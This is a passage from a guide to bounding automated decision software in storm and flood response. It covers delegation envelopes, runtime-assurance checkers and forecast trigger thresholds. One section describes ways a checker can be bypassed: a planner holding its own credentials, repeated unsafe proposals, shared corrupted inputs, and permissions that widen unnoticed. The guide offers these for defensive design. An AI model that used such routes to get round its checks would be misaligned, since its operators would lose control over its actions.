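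| Caps | How many, and how much money? | Ten small orders add up to a huge one |
| Expiry | When does the permission end? | Last winter's limits still apply after the company has sold two depots |
| Stop rule | When must it give up or halt? | It phones the same unreachable crew all night |
| Escalation contact | Whom does it call, and who is next? | A phone rings in an empty office |
| Fallback state | What safe condition does it return to? | A generator stops halfway along an exposed coast road |

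Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort actions into those a system may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In their example of a hospital discharge system, the software may compare medication lists on its own and draft instructions for a clinician, but it may never sign the discharge order. They also say that somebody must decide in advance whether a system may keep trying, because without a deadline or a limit on attempts it can run indefinitely. They consulted two experienced practitioners on the scheme but have not yet tested it on a working system.

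The fallback state needs particular care because the system will use it when something else has already failed. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes that remotely driven vehicles should operate only where they can reach a safe state without the remote driver or the data connection. By the same reasoning, the storm company's fallback can't rely on the internet link whose loss may have triggered it, so the call to the duty manager should go over a separate phone line.

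### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an operational envelope comes from the operational design domain, a term used in automated driving. SAE International uses it for the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. A robot taxi's domain might be the streets of one city, in daylight, without snow. *Setting AI in context* (2022) states that nobody can guarantee the system's behaviour to any level of safety outside the domain. It also states that engineers have no agreed way to show that a description of the domain is complete. Utilities have the same problem when they write an envelope.

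Shipping has adapted the idea in a way that suits utilities better. The International Maritime Organization adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, which took effect on 1 July according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) explains that, in the code's terms, a design domain applies to one function, while the operational envelope applies to the whole ship. Suppose fog blocks the cameras' view but the radar still works. The camera function is outside its domain, so the ship is in a degraded state, but it may still be within its envelope. If the radar also fails, the ship may leave its envelope, and it should then enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance.

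The storm company can use the same distinction. If its list of generators is out of date, the software should stop moving generators, but it can still call up crews.

A design domain describes what a machine can do safely, but a utility's envelope must also state what the machine is allowed to do. Software that can book two hundred hotel rooms may not have permission to do so. The envelope therefore needs a spending cap, an expiry date and a named contact.

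### A formula for permission

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, express such a permission as a formula. They call it a delegation envelope:

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

In words, D is the set of actions the system may take alone. It contains every action a, out of all the actions A that the system could take, that meets four conditions at once. The symbol ∧ means "and". (The original adds a small t to most symbols, because permissions and facts change over time.)

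Suppose the storm software wants to move generator 7 from the central depot to the north yard before tonight's wind.

| Symbol | Condition | Test for generator 7 |
|---|---|---|
| σ (sigma) | Meaning: the action fits the task | The move prepares for wind damage, not for a summer fair |
| ε (epsilon) | Evidence: the grounds are admissible | The forecast is recent and comes from the approved service |
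| π (pi) | Procedure: the method is the approved one | The software has checked the route and logged the move |
| ι (iota) | Authority: the permission covers it | Generator 7 is a spare, and the move is within the cap |

The software may move the generator only if all four conditions hold. One failure rules it out, however strong the other three are.

Sometimes the software can't be sure that a condition holds. Armesto and Kolb's second formula allows an action when

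Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K ] ≥ α(R(a))

Pr is the probability that all four conditions hold. The bar means "given", h is the record of what has happened so far, and K is the written permission. R(a) is the action's severity score. The threshold α (alpha) never falls as severity rises, so a more serious action needs at least as much certainty as a minor one, and usually more.

Suppose the company sets α at 90 per cent for crew standby and 95 per cent for generators. For a proposed move of generator 7, the software assigns a probability of 100 per cent to the meaning and procedure conditions and 98 per cent to the evidence condition. It assigns only 94 per cent to the authority condition, because a hospital sometimes reserves the generator and the register may be out of date. The probability that all four conditions hold is then between 92 and 94 per cent, depending on how often the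 evidence and authority conditions fail together. This is below 95 per cent, so the software must request confirmation. If the depot confirms by phone that nobody has reserved the generator, which more computing could not have established, the probability rises to 98 per cent and the software may go ahead.

This is the probability that the action is permitted. The chance of a storm belongs in the trigger, which the company has to choose separately.

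The second formula's threshold depends on the severity of the action but not on the harm of waiting, which is a weakness in emergency work. A public earthquake alert reaches millions of people, so a high severity score could block it for lack of certainty while the shaking arrives. Whoever sets α has to allow for that harm. The probabilities are also hard to obtain, and Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that builds such systems, present no test of the framework. Most conditions in a storm envelope are plain facts, such as the age of a file, so the yes-or-no version will usually do.

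### A complete storm envelope

The following page covers crews and mobile generators for the storm company. We assume that the company has thirty crews, that a day's standby costs $2,250 per crew, and that moving a generator costs $2,500.

| Part | Written limit |
|---|---|
| Title and owner | Storm standby, version 4, signed by the head of operations |
| Hazard and area | Wind damage to overhead lines in the coastal service area. Not snow, ice or flooding |
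| Trigger | Forecast gusts of 90 km/h or more, due between 5 and 36 hours from now |
| Required inputs | National forecast issued less than 6 hours ago. Second forecast service within 20 km/h of it. Crew roster and flood warnings less than 1 hour old. For generator moves, a generator register less than 12 hours old |
| May do alone | Put crews on standby at listed depots and book their rooms. Move spare generators to listed yards |
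| Must ask first | Exceed a cap. Move a reserved generator. Call up crews for wind due in under 5 hours |
| Must never do | Switch power on or off. Connect a generator. Send crews out to repair lines. Change this page |
| Caps | 20 crews and 4 generators committed at any time. 60,000 dollars for each storm |
| Reserves | Always leave 6 rested crews and 2 spare generators uncommitted. No crews at a depot under a flood warning |
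| Stand-down | Release crews after two newly issued forecasts in a row below 75 km/h |
| Expiry | Each standby starts at most 12 hours before the wind is due and lasts 24 hours, unless the duty manager extends it. The whole permission ends on 30 April |
| Stop rule | Stop everything if the duty manager orders it, or if either forecast is missing, too old or in conflict with the other. If another input fails, suspend only the actions that need it. Give up on any task after three attempts |
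| Escalation contact | Duty manager by phone, the deputy after 10 minutes, the head of operations after 20. Make an early call if the national forecast reaches 4 hours old |
| Fallback state | No new call-ups or moves. Crews already called up keep their orders. Generators on the road go to the nearest listed yard. Only the duty manager can restart the system |

The five-hour minimum in the trigger matches the crews' preparation time. With less notice, crews might still be on the road when the wind arrives, so a person should weigh that risk.

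Three evenings in one winter show how the page works.

On the first evening, the national forecast is two hours old and predicts gusts of 104 km/h in 20 hours, while the second service predicts 98 km/h. The software estimates that the company will need fourteen crews and two generators, at a cost of $36,500. All the limits are met, so the software sends the call-up, moves two spare generators and shows the duty manager what it has done.

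The response to the second storm falls only partly within the envelope. Both services forecast winds of about 96 km/h in 15 hours, but the damage estimate calls for twenty-four crews. The budget would cover them and six rested crews would remain, but the cap is twenty. The software calls up twenty at once and asks the duty manager to approve four more. If she doesn't answer, the company still has most of the crews it needs. A badly written system would have waited for her approval before calling up any of the twenty-four.

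On the third evening, the weather feed stops. The last forecast showed gusts of 115 km/h, now nine hours away, and nine crews are already on standby. When that forecast is six hours old, the system enters its fallback state, even though the storm looks like the worst of the winter. The nine crews stay where they are. The duty manager, who had an early call two hours before, reads the latest forecast on the weather service's website and calls up eleven more crews herself, which she may do because the envelope limits only the software.

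Before the season starts, the company should test the software at values on either side of every numerical limit in the envelope. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a way to generate such tests automatically from written rules. The tests would include gusts of 89 and 90, forecasts aged five hours 59 minutes and exactly six hours, and requests for 20 and 21 crews. Programmers often confuse "less than six" with "six or less", and the mistake rarely shows in an ordinary demonstration.

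### A separate checker

The company shouldn't rely on its forecasting software to enforce these limits, because one fault could both corrupt the plan and stop the software from keeping within the limits. The usual remedy is run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a system's commands while it operates. One well-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). Simplex pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a switch transfers control between them. Simplex is a form of conditional autonomy because the capable controller stays in control only while the conditions for safe operation hold.

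Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's Auto GCAS system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The unverified controller here was the pilot, but the system would work the same way with a neural network at the controls, because it checks where the aircraft is heading, not how the controller chose that course.

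At the storm company, the planner is the forecasting and AI software, and the checker is a short program that contains the limits written on the page.

1. The planner sends a request in a fixed format that gives the action, the number of crews, the depot, the start time and the cost.
2. The checker fetches the forecasts, the roster and the running totals itself. It doesn't use the planner's copies.
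3. It calculates what the totals and reserves would be if the request went ahead.
4. If every limit would still hold, the checker passes the request to the messaging system, which accepts call-ups from nowhere else.
5. If the request would break a limit but the inputs are sound, the checker refuses it and, where the page allows, asks the duty manager. The planner can go on making other requests.
6. If either forecast fails, or the planner stops sending its regular "still running" signal, the checker disconnects the planner and starts the fallback routine. That routine blocks new call-ups, diverts any generators on the road and phones the duty manager.
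7. The fallback state remains in force until the duty manager restarts the system.

Auto GCAS has to replace a bad command with a good one because an aircraft needs constant control, but a utility can often just refuse a request. If the checker crashes, all automatic call-ups stop, because the messaging system accepts them only from the checker. A small independent timer should therefore phone the duty manager when the checker stops responding.

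The switch has to act while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. The storm company's equivalent of braking distance is the time it takes to reach a manager plus the five hours crews need. If the first call came only when the forecast was six hours old, there might no longer be enough time, so the first call comes at four hours.

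For some equipment, engineers can prove that the backup will work. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) let a neural network control voltage in a simulated local power grid, with a conventional controller as the backup. They calculated the conditions from which the backup could always keep the voltage within limits, and set the system to switch to the backup before the grid left those conditions. The voltage stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. The storm company has no equations for crews and hotels that would support such a proof. Its checker can guarantee that the software never commits a twenty-first crew without approval, but it can't show that twenty is a sensible limit.

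### When a checker gives false comfort

A checker protects the company only if nothing can bypass it. If the planner has a password for the messaging system, it can send messages the checker has refused.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a checker that sometimes makes mistakes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a checker that wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe proposals. If a planner can submit ten different unsafe proposals and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 per cent. Repetition doesn't defeat exact tests, such as counting crews, because a request for twenty-one crews fails every time. But the envelope should limit the number of attempts, because it can defeat a checker that estimates risk.

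The checker also needs data independent of the AI's. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that, in a simulated power network with corrupted data, a checker using the same data as the AI approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, while one with independent meter readings approved 3.1 per cent. The storm company's wind gauges can't confirm a forecast for tomorrow, so the page requires a second forecast service. Even two services may share satellites and weather models, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

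Another risk is that people will switch off a checker that interferes too often. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions last. This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance, though it looks odd for a collision-avoidance system. One pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

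### Stale and misleading inputs

A stale input often looks fresh. If the weather feed breaks and a server keeps resending the last file, each copy has a new arrival time. The checker should therefore calculate a forecast's age from when the weather service issued it. This fault shows up as a run of identical values, since real forecasts nearly always change a little from one issue to the next.

Missing data can do more damage than old data. If a program records a lost wind reading as zero, a broken feed looks like calm weather. The software then does nothing and alerts nobody, and the company discovers the fault when the lines come down. The health checks must raise an alarm when data are missing, as well as when readings are dangerous.

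Some inputs are fresh but wrong. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an AI agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule had stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. A weather feed could fail in a similar way if its supplier changed from kilometres an hour to knots. A dangerous gust of 91 km/h would arrive as 49 and look safe. A check for impossible numbers would miss the mistake, but comparing the value with the second service's forecast would reveal it. Fresh data can also report a danger that doesn't exist, as the false earthquake alert of December 2025 did.

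Auto GCAS makes no automatic recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. For the same reason, the storm software shouldn't guess when an input fails.

### Flickering around the trigger

Forecasts rise and fall as new measurements come in. If the same value both starts and ends a standby, small changes in the forecast can make the software start and end it repeatedly. Using separate values for starting and ending prevents this.

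| Forecast gust (km/h) | Start and stop at 90 | Start at 90, stop after two below 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Call up | Call up |
| 88 | Release | Hold |
| 91 | Call up | Hold |
| 86 | Release | Hold |
| 93 | Call up | Hold |

With a single value, the crews receive five messages and may stop believing them, but with two values they receive only one. Engineers call the gap between the values hysteresis, and home thermostats use it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every minute. Damare and colleagues use the same idea in their switch, which returns control to the neural network only when the voltage seems likely to stay safe for several time steps.

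If the forecast settles at 80, the gap means the company pays for crews it would not have called up at that level. The expiry rule limits this cost by ending each standby after 24 hours unless the duty manager extends it.

The system can also switch repeatedly in and out of its fallback state if a poor connection keeps failing and recovering. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as conditions improve from "latched" ones, which wait for a separate release. The storm page uses a latch that only the duty manager can release. A latch suits a system with hours to spare, but would be a poor choice where nobody was available to release it.

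### Steps that are safe singly but harmful together

A checker that looks at one request at a time can approve a series of steps that nobody would have approved as a whole. For example, the software may call up twenty crews for Monday's storm, release them, and call up the other ten on Tuesday. Both call-ups are within the cap, but the company may have no rested crews when the worst storm arrives on Wednesday morning. The log contains only approvals, so the fault is visible only in the totals.

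Armesto and Kolb deal with this by requiring that each step be permitted and that the whole sequence pass a test, G, which covers matters such as order, accumulated risk and separation of duties. In their example, an employee may draft payments and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment.

On the storm page, the reserves serve as G. Because the software must always hold back six rested crews, it could have called up only four on Tuesday. Caps must also count everything already committed. If the limit of twenty applied to each request separately, two requests could call up all thirty crews.

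### Permission that widens unnoticed

Suppose a payroll clerk adds a new harbour depot to the company's shared list of sites. The storm software reads that list, so it can now send crews there. The signed page hasn't changed, and nobody has considered whether a seafront depot is a safe place to wait for a storm. The page should name the depots or refer to a list that only its owner can edit.

Armesto and Kolb show why small additions need a new decision. If the possible actions stay the same and no condition is loosened, the set of permitted actions can't grow. That guarantee no longer holds once somebody adds an action, a tool or a role, even if a new safety check comes with it. An update that lets the software book coaches as well as hotel rooms is therefore a new permission, and the head of operations should sign it.

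Repeated exceptions can also shift a limit. If the duty manager approves twenty-two crews in five storms in a row, someone may raise the cap to save her the phone calls. The higher cap may well be right, but the cap's owner should decide whether to raise it after checking whether the extra crews had work to do.

The usual sign that the envelope has widened is a log entry that doesn't match the written limits, such as an unfamiliar depot or supplier. Comparing the written limits each month with what the software's accounts and passwords allow it to do should reveal the gap before the software uses it.

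Sources differ on how much to retest when the planner changes. Hobbs and colleagues say one advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers needn't verify the safety mechanism again each time. Arora and colleagues would rerun the boundary and escalation tests after every model upgrade. Both positions are reasonable. The cap on crews holds whatever planner the company installs, but a new planner may choose worse depots within the cap or ask for approval far more often, and the boundary tests take little effort to repeat.

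In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that organisations should tie any delegation to stated assumptions and keep those assumptions up to date. He proposes "invalidation latency" as one measure of whether accountability survives change. The storm company could apply the idea in a drill by simulating a depot closure and timing how long the software keeps trying to send crews there.

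## Testing the forecast and setting the trigger

The storm company's page sets its trigger at gusts of 90 kilometres an hour. Whether 90 is better than 80 or 100 depends on how reliable the forecast is and how serious each kind of mistake is. The company should check the forecast first, because a trigger based on wrong probabilities will be wrong even if the company estimates the consequences carefully.

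Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, surveyed 28 people and interviewed six who work on anticipatory action, the aid agencies' term for acting on a forecast before a disaster. The answers suggested that agencies don't routinely test how well a forecast predicts the quantity that triggers their action, and that they often choose a forecast because it is available and its provider has a good reputation. The sample was small and not representative, but the finding is believable because several respondents said they had no research staff to do the testing.

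### Replaying past forecasts

In a replay, an organisation takes forecasts from past years, applies the proposed trigger to each one, and compares the result with what happened. Suppose a state agency wants to move pumps, boats and generators to a river town before floods. It collects the forecasts for 200 past rainstorms, 30 of which caused floods. Each forecast gave the probability of a flood three days later.

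| Forecast probability of a flood | Number of forecasts | Floods that followed | Share followed by a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that floods occurred as often as predicted. Real results are usually less exact. With only ten forecasts at 70 per cent, five or nine floods would be unremarkable. But if floods had followed 40 per cent of the thirty forecasts at 20 per cent, the agency should start treating a 20 per cent forecast as closer to 40 per cent.

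A calibrated forecast can still be useless if it doesn't help the agency decide which storms to prepare for. A forecaster who gave a 15 per cent chance before every storm, for example, would match the long-run frequency. The agency therefore also needs to count hits, misses and false alarms at several thresholds. The next table gives these counts for the three-day forecasts and for one-day forecasts of the same storms.

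| Stage supplies at or above | Three days: hits | Misses | False alarms | One day: hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 5 | 75 | 23 | 7 | 37 |
| 20% | 21 | 9 | 39 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| 40% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 70% | 7 | 23 | 3 | 14 | 16 | 6 |

With a threshold of 20 per cent, the agency catches 21 of the 30 floods at either lead time, but waiting until the last day cuts the false alarms from 39 to 19. If the trucks need two days to reach the town, the last-day forecast comes too late. Thompson and Gibbins describe three solutions: acting faster, accepting a less certain forecast, or improving the forecast. An organisation usually has most control over how fast it acts.

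The replay has to include storms that did not cause floods. If the agency studied only the 30 floods, whichever forecaster predicted floods most often would look best. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, warn about this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The agency should also replay the version of the forecast it will actually use, since weather services keep changing their models. It should choose the threshold on one set of years and check it on another, because the best threshold in any short record is partly due to luck.

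### From costs to a threshold

The counts show how each threshold would have performed, but which one is best also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Let p be the probability of a flood. If the agency acts and no flood comes, it wastes an amount F. If it doesn't act and a flood comes, it loses an amount M more than it would have lost by acting. The average cost of acting wrongly is (1 − p) × F, and the average cost of wrongly doing nothing is p × M. Acting is the better choice when

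p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the agency should act when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose staging costs $1.5 million and prevents $10 million of damage if the flood comes. A needless staging wastes $1.5 million, so F = 1.5. A missed flood costs the agency the $10 million it could have prevented, less the $1.5 million it saved by not staging, so M = 8.5. The threshold is 1.5 / (1.5 + 8.5), or 15 per cent. At a forecast of 20 per cent, staging prevents an average of $2 million of damage and costs $1.5 million. At 10 per cent it prevents an average of only $1 million, so the agency should not stage. A common mistake is to set M at the full $10 million, which counts the cost of staging twice and gives a threshold of 13 per cent.

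Forecasters usually write the same rule as a ratio. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) defines it as acting when the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss, here 1.5/10. F and M make it easier to account for an action that keeps some of its value when no flood comes. If the agency can return half of its supplies to stock, F falls to 0.75 while M stays at 8.5, and the threshold drops to about 8 per cent.

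The replay can confirm the answer. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on rain forecasts for the next six hours, adds up the cost of protection for every hit and false alarm and the loss for every miss. For the three-day forecasts above, the same method gives a total of $200 million with a threshold of 10 per cent, $180 million at 20 per cent, $195 million at 40 per cent and $245 million at 70 per cent. A threshold of 15 per cent picks out the same storms as 20 per cent because no forecast fell between 10 and 20. Never staging and staging before every storm would each have cost $300 million. A perfect forecast would have reduced the total to $45 million, so the real one, at the 20 per cent threshold, achieves a little under half of the possible saving.

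At a threshold of 15 per cent, 39 of the 60 stagings in the replay were needless, but people who manage disasters may find that less troubling than engineers expect. Thomas Manzini, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, ran tabletop exercises with emergency practitioners in Florida. They were open to working with 50 per cent accuracy if the information arrived within a day, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes training for 91 practitioners, who asked only one question about how well the model had done in tests. They mainly wanted its output to fit their existing work.

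Both accounts concern software that grades building damage from drone pictures after a hurricane, which is a different task from forecasting. A wrong grade may send an inspector to the wrong street, where somebody will notice the mistake. The Florida answers support using fast, rough information when mistakes are easy to correct, but they don't justify an evacuation order that is wrong half the time.

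### Acting in two steps

The rule above applies when the agency must decide now or not at all. Often the agency can take a cheap step on a weak early signal and decide on the expensive one later.

Suppose the agency can spend $100,000 to load its trucks and put drivers on call, which lets it finish staging within the last day. Three days ahead, the forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of a flood, too low for full staging. Past forecasts of this kind rose to 55 per cent by the last day in one case out of ten and fell to 5 per cent in the other nine. At 55 per cent, staging costs $1.5 million and prevents an average of $5.5 million of damage, a gain of $4 million. A 10 per cent chance of gaining $4 million is worth $400,000, so loading the trucks is worth the $100,000.

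Waiting can be better than staging at once, even when the early forecast is above the threshold. Suppose the forecast probability is 20 per cent, with a 30 per cent chance of rising to 55 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of falling to 5 per cent. Staging at once gains $500,000 on average. Loading the trucks and waiting gains $1.1 million, because the agency avoids most of the needless stagings. This advantage disappears if the road to the town may flood before the last day.

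*Ready, Set & Go! An anticipatory action system against droughts* (Guimarães Nobre, Towner and colleagues, 2024) describes a drought trigger system that the World Food Programme and the national weather institute were piloting in 11 districts of Mozambique. Each month, the system uses a seasonal forecast to get the probability of a severe drought, one that occurs about every six or seven years. In Chibuto district, for example, if the August forecast for October and November passes its threshold, staff begin preparations such as paperwork for purchases. If the September forecast also passes its own threshold, the programme releases the money and work starts in the district.

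To choose the two thresholds, the researchers replayed forecasts from 1993 to 2021. For each district, pair of months and rainfall measure, they tried all 10,201 combinations of values from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of one percentage point. They then kept two sets of triggers. "General" triggers, for normal years, allow fewer false alarms than "emergency" triggers, which a district uses when a recent drought or food shortage has left its people badly placed to survive another. This applies the cost rule, with a higher M for more vulnerable districts.

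The researchers found an acceptable general trigger for 61 per cent of Mozambique's districts when they required a single alert, and for 76 per cent when they required two. The average trigger caught 61 to 77 per cent of past severe droughts, and 10 to 16 per cent of its alerts were false, depending on the season and the set of triggers.

Those figures probably overstate how well the trigger works. A 29-year record contains only four or five severe droughts for a given district and season, and with 10,201 pairs to choose from, some will fit so few events by chance. The false-alarm count also excludes alerts that were followed by a milder drought. *Forecasting, thresholds, and triggers* (Pasqui and Quaresima, 2023), an earlier study of Mozambique, reported a similar hit rate of 74 per cent but found that 59 per cent of alerts were false. The newer design may well be better, but the difference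 in counting could account for part of the gap in false alarms.

Splitting the trigger into two steps also protects the budget. *Anticipatory action* (2022), an account by the UN's humanitarian office, reports that for sudden disasters such as floods, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund pays for readiness at the first signal and reserves the money for full action until the second. Thompson and Gibbins suggest adding a way to withdraw a trigger when later forecasts weaken, much as the storm company's stand-down rule releases crews. But they would keep a new scheme simple, because people need to understand a trigger before they trust it.

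### Basis risk

Even when the forecast is right, the trigger may not match the harm. Gusts of 85 kilometres an hour after a week of rain can bring down more trees than gusts of 95 on dry ground, but only the stronger gusts would make the storm company's software call up crews. Insurers and aid agencies call this gap between what a trigger measures and the harm people suffer "basis risk".

Thompson and Gibbins use the term more broadly, for any mismatch between the action that happens and the action people expected or needed. They separate two causes. One is the uncertainty of a single event. If an agency acts on well-calibrated forecasts of 75 per cent, the event will not occur one time in four, even though nobody has made a mistake. The other is model error, where the forecast probabilities are wrong. A replay can reveal model error only if the record contains enough events.

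The two causes hurt different parties. An insurer with many contracts can average out single events, so its main worry is a faulty model, a risk it limits by renewing contracts often. A village can't average out its losses, so if the trigger misses its flood, the scheme's good record elsewhere doesn't help.

In 2016 an African insurance scheme failed to pay out for a drought in Malawi, partly because its model used unsuitable data about what farmers had planted. Mexico received nothing from a disaster bond after Hurricane Odile in 2014, and a reduced sum after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. Those payments depended on the air pressure at the centre of each storm, and a private storm chaser's unofficial readings strongly influenced the final estimates. If a rule pays in full on one side of a threshold and nothing on the other, a single pressure reading can decide the whole payment. Thompson and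 Gibbins suggest payments that rise gradually with severity, so that a small measurement error would change the payment less.

The best check is to test the trigger against past records of harm as well as weather. A utility can do this because it has years of outage reports. The storm company can compare forecast gusts with the number of broken lines, and may find it needs a lower trigger when the ground is wet. Guimarães Nobre and colleagues had no such data for most districts, so they defined a severe drought partly by how often an aid programme could sensibly act.

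A later observation can also catch a drought that the forecast missed. The UN's drought trigger for Chad uses rain forecasts from March to June, with a threshold of a 42.5 per cent probability of below-average rain over at least a fifth of the region. In September it also compares vegetation growth with a threshold of 80 per cent of the long-term average. Help that starts in September is later than ideal but still comes before the worst of the hunger.

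### AI weather forecasts and record-breaking events

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while traditional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere. The AI models are faster and now usually more accurate on ordinary days. But triggers depend on forecasts of extreme days, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether AI models are more accurate for those.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies that compared AI and physics-based models on extreme weather. AI models mostly did better on extreme temperatures and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tended to do better on the intensity of events. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched an American physics-based model on the storm's path but underestimated its low-level winds. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a similar weakness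 in forecasting heavy rain. The European forecasting centre's AI model beat its physics-based one on rainfall between 1 and 10 millimetres, but predicted heavier falls too rarely and did worse on them.

Events that break records are harder still, because the training data contain nothing as extreme at that place. The largest test in the review covered almost 250,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. The European centre's physics-based model beat three leading AI models on all three kinds of record at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

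Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that such tests are unfair. Developers trained those AI models to give a single value with the smallest average error, which pushes forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes and away from extremes. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, sets of fifty or more forecasts that together give a probability. In 2022, between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble. The AI models' lead was smaller when measured at weather stations, where 50 to 52 per cent of records were higher than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

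The AI ensembles were also better calibrated. Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics-based ensemble predicted, and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted. If the physics-based ensemble's error were the same at every probability, an agency with a threshold of 15 per cent would have to act when that ensemble's raw forecast reached about 10 per cent.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after the same statistical adjustment was applied to each model's output, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The ranking hardly changed for record-breaking thresholds. These older AI models' forecasts therefore contain useful information about records, but a user who reads the raw numbers will miss it.

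An AI ensemble is now probably the better basis for a heat trigger. Whether the same is true for wind and heavy rain is unclear, because Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature in a single year. The storm company's greatest risk lies in forecasts of peak gusts. If a model places a storm correctly but forecasts gusts of 80 kilometres an hour when they will reach 100, a trigger set at 90 will not fire. The company should replay any new model before switching to it, and should expect to need a different trigger. It could also use a hybrid, in which machine learning corrects a physics-based forecast. Messori and colleagues found that hybrids gave some of the largest and most consistent gains.

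Which model is better can also depend on the cost of protection relative to the potential loss. In one study, the European centre's physics-based model was more valuable where protection was relatively cheap, because it caught more events, while its AI model was more valuable where protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. A company might reasonably use the physics-based model to put crews on standby and the AI model to decide on costlier measures.

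### AI flood forecasts

AI flood models have improved quickly too. Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) tested Hapi, a model of American rivers, against GloFAS, an established global flood forecasting system, and other methods. Hapi had the best combined score for catching floods and avoiding false alarms in 20 of 21 comparisons. Two and three days ahead, it scored best for every size of flood tested, up to those expected once in 100 years. But the test gave Hapi reconstructions of the actual weather. In real use it would have to rely on a weather forecast, which adds its own errors.

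A low false-alarm rate on rare floods can mislead, because a model that seldom predicts such floods will raise few false alarms even if it misses many of them. *AIFL* (2026), on a global river model, reports that at most 15 per cent of the model's predictions were false for floods with return periods of up to five years, and none for rarer floods. A buyer should also ask how many floods the model missed. *AIFL* usefully compares each prediction with the model's own history, so a model that always underestimates river flow can still signal an exceptional flood.

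Some models may be unable to predict a flow high enough to reach a high trigger. *HydroTuring* (2026) fed increasingly extreme rain, up to ten times the largest storm in the test record, to a publicly released AI flood model. Only 35 of the 526 millimetres of added rain became river flow in the model. Much more would run off real ground already soaked by a great storm. The test used simplified inputs and an average river basin, not the full forecasting system, but a utility can run a similar check on its own model. If the highest flow the model can produce is below the trigger, the automation will not activate even in the worst flood.

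Probabilities from these models also need care. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten copies of a flood model on 269 river basins in western Canada and compared the copies' disagreement with their actual errors. The errors were about twice as large as the disagreement implied at ordinary flows, and about 18 times as large at flows beyond the training record. Those record flows could be identified only afterwards, whereas an operator has only the model's prediction at the time. When the results were sorted by predicted flow, the errors at the highest flows were about four times as large as the disagreement implied.

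That is enough to stop a trigger from firing when it should. Suppose the ten copies predict a peak near 500 cubic metres a second, typically differing from the average by 10, and the town floods at 540. No copy reaches 540, so a simple count gives a flood probability of zero. If the true error is about four times the disagreement, the probability is a little under 20 per cent, and the agency should be loading trucks. A single correction for all flows wouldn't fix this, because the disagreement understates the error more as the river rises.

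An organisation can rarely test a trigger for very rare events properly. A 30-year record, for example, has only about one chance in four of containing a 100-year flood. It is safer to set the automatic trigger at a level reached several times in the record, such as a five-year flood, and to have it start actions that would also help in a bigger one. When a forecast approaches the highest value on record, the software should still act but also call the duty manager, because the model and the replay provide little evidence about what happens beyond that level.

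### Objections to the cost rule

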